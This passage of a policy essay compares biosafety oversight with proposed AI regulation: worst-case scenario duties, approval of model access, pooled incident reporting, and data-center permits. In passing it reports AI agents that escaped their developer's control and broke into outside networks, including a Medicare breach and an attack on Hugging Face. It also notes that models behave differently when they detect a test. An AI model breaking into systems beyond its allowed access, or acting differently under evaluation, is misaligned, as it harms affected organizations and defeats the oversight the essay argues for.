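A duty to describe a worst case is of little use if the developer can pick a mild one, as University Associates did with anthrax. The closest existing rule is in the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary 2025 code of practice explains how, and developers who sign it agree to write scenarios for four dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. But the developers write the scenarios themselves and send them to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary. The code gives outsiders whom a model might harm no way to read the full scenarios and object to them in court, as Roxbury residents could with the anthrax calculation.

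Australia's proposal would make companies "identify and manage serious risks," which also leaves the first choice of scenario to them. The Medicare breach shows why outsiders should help choose. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct consequences minor but said that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. A useful worst case would assume that the same AI agent broke into the network of a hospital or power company. Justice Spina read the Massachusetts act as calling for this kind of worst case.

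AI companies might object that someone could imagine a catastrophe involving almost any software. Justice Cordy had a similar worry about nursing homes and food plants. A rule could answer this objection by covering only the most capable models and having an outside body choose a few scenarios for all of them.

Accident-free tests can't replace a worst-case analysis, for the same reason that applied to Karl Johnson's record of infections. If an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without breaking into anything, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper limit on its break-in rate at 3/3,000, or one in 1,000 tasks. A company that then ran the agent a million times could see up to 1,000 break-ins without contradicting the test. This limit also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but researchers have found that models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test.

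### Approval of the work as well as the building

The Boston Public Health Commission can refuse individual projects at the Albany Street laboratory, but a city that approves a data center has no similar power over the AI models run there, which the operator may replace several times a year.

Australia's proposed conditions would apply to the activity of training AI. Companies with permission for large-scale training would have binding duties, including reporting "reportable AI incidents" to the federal government, according to IBTimes Australia's *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). These duties would apply only to training in Australia, and OpenAI's agent belonged to an American company. The parliamentary committee also recommended a licence for AI infrastructure, but the licence's standards would deal with power, water and location, so a company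 could meet them all and still give an untested agent free access to the internet.

That decision is the closest equivalent to starting a new experiment. The Medicare breach happened before the model's release, so a review at release would have come too late. Reviewers would have to approve a new model's access to the outside world, and perhaps the training itself.

Nobody could approve every task an agent performs, since OpenAI's retrospective review alone covered billions of runs. Biosafety committees review whole projects rather than each procedure, and they set conditions, such as the screening of mosquito eggs in Hamilton. Someone reviewing AI systems could likewise review kinds of work and set conditions, for instance by requiring that an unreleased agent have access only to a copy of the internet until it had passed certain tests.

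The committees in Hamilton and Boston also show the limits of this method. Boston's reviewers approved the hybrid coronavirus, and the federal agency that might have objected heard about it afterwards. AI developers would complain, with some justice, that a committee that met monthly could not keep up with their work. Reviewers would also need enough technical knowledge to question the company, and few people with that knowledge work outside the industry. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government where it would find them.

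### Counting the risk across all facilities

Electricity regulators already consider the combined demand of data centers, because a grid can fail even when no single customer asks for too much. The Texas grid operator was preparing to study a group of projects together to see how much power it could allot to each, but Abbott's order put the study on hold. Australia's proposal would apply its strictest rules to any data center of more than 100 megawatts, and to any company whose data centers together reached 150 megawatts, even if each was smaller.

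No government appears to keep a similar total for the harm AI systems might do. If one run in ten million ended in a break-in, evaluators who watched 3,000 runs would have a 99.97 percent chance of seeing none, but a billion runs would produce about 100. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and by October the company had told more than 100 organizations about incidents in which its agents had acted against people's intentions. The two figures may not cover the same runs, so they do not give a reliable rate, but they show that a company's agents can be very safe on an average run and still cause frequent trouble.

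Anthropic's models had also broken into other organizations' systems, though the company told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no case involving an Australian government website. Counting such incidents across the industry requires reports from every developer. A 2025 California law comes close to this by requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, which must publish anonymous summaries from 2027. But the law's definition mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it might not have covered the Medicare breach. Near misses, like unreported needlesticks, matter because they are common enough to count before a disaster happens.

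Australia's planned requirement to notify the government quickly would probably cover breaches like the one in June. But Australia would still have only a partial list of breaches, as Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing would have had if each had counted only its own laboratory SARS infection. The network of AI safety institutes that the committee wants to use for evaluations could also pool these reports across countries.

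People may hide accidents when they fear punishment, as the National Research Council warned about laboratory workers. The Australian committee would therefore stop regulators from using certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, but let them investigate independently. The government's November announcement did not include that protection, and its review had suggested new criminal penalties. The committee's compromise seems sensible, because a company may search its old records less carefully if it expects prosecution, and may spend too little on preventing the next breach if it expects no consequences.

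### Local permits as leverage over AI

Steller argued in the *Arizona Daily Star* that data centers give the public some leverage over technology companies. The companies need land, water and a grid connection, which a public body can often refuse. On this view, people who cannot vote on AI itself should use their vote on data centers. He cited the agents that escaped OpenAI's control and attacked Hugging Face, another technology company, as a sign that the more extreme fears about AI had begun to come true.

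The Boston dispute gives this argument some support, since pressure from residents there improved a study of dangers to people far away. A governor or council could demand an AI developer's safety evaluations before approving a data center's connection to the grid. Texas has already shown that a state will demand information from companies if the grid depends on it. Developers may also need more power as the computers in their data centers change, which would let officials ask again, whereas Boston's city councilors were dealing with a building finished years earlier.

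Turner Lee and West took the opposing view in their Brookings Institution article, *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). A moratorium applies equally to computing for a dangerous model and storage for a hospital's records. The Arizona Chamber of Commerce and Industry mocked supporters of a moratorium by inviting them to give up online banking, navigation and telehealth. Steller conceded that daily life depends on data centers. A halt may also delay useful research. When Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI might help find a treatment.

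Refusing a new data center also leaves existing ones running, and the developer may find another site or, as with Project Blue, pursue the project at the same one. A national moratorium would be harder to avoid, but companies could still train AI systems abroad.

Local bargaining also tends to produce local benefits, like the park at Murayama. A data center developer can offer to pay for power lines, muffle its fans and recycle its water, and a council that accepts may have no further reason to object. If most opponents of data centers want lower bills, companies can satisfy them without making any AI model safer.

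The law may also limit the reasons a council can give for refusing a data center. In 1983 the US Supreme Court allowed California to halt new nuclear plants because the state's reasons were economic. The state could not have halted them over radiation safety, which federal law reserved for the federal government. If Congress ever takes over AI safety in the same way, a council that refused a data center over the safety of its models would be in a weaker legal position than one that refused it over its water use.

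A permit is probably most useful for getting information. A county has few people who can evaluate a model, but it can require a developer to publish an independent evaluation before construction begins. The county would not need to judge the evaluation, just as Boston's residents did not have to find every mistake in NIH's draft. Someone with authority over the company would still have to act on what the evaluators found.
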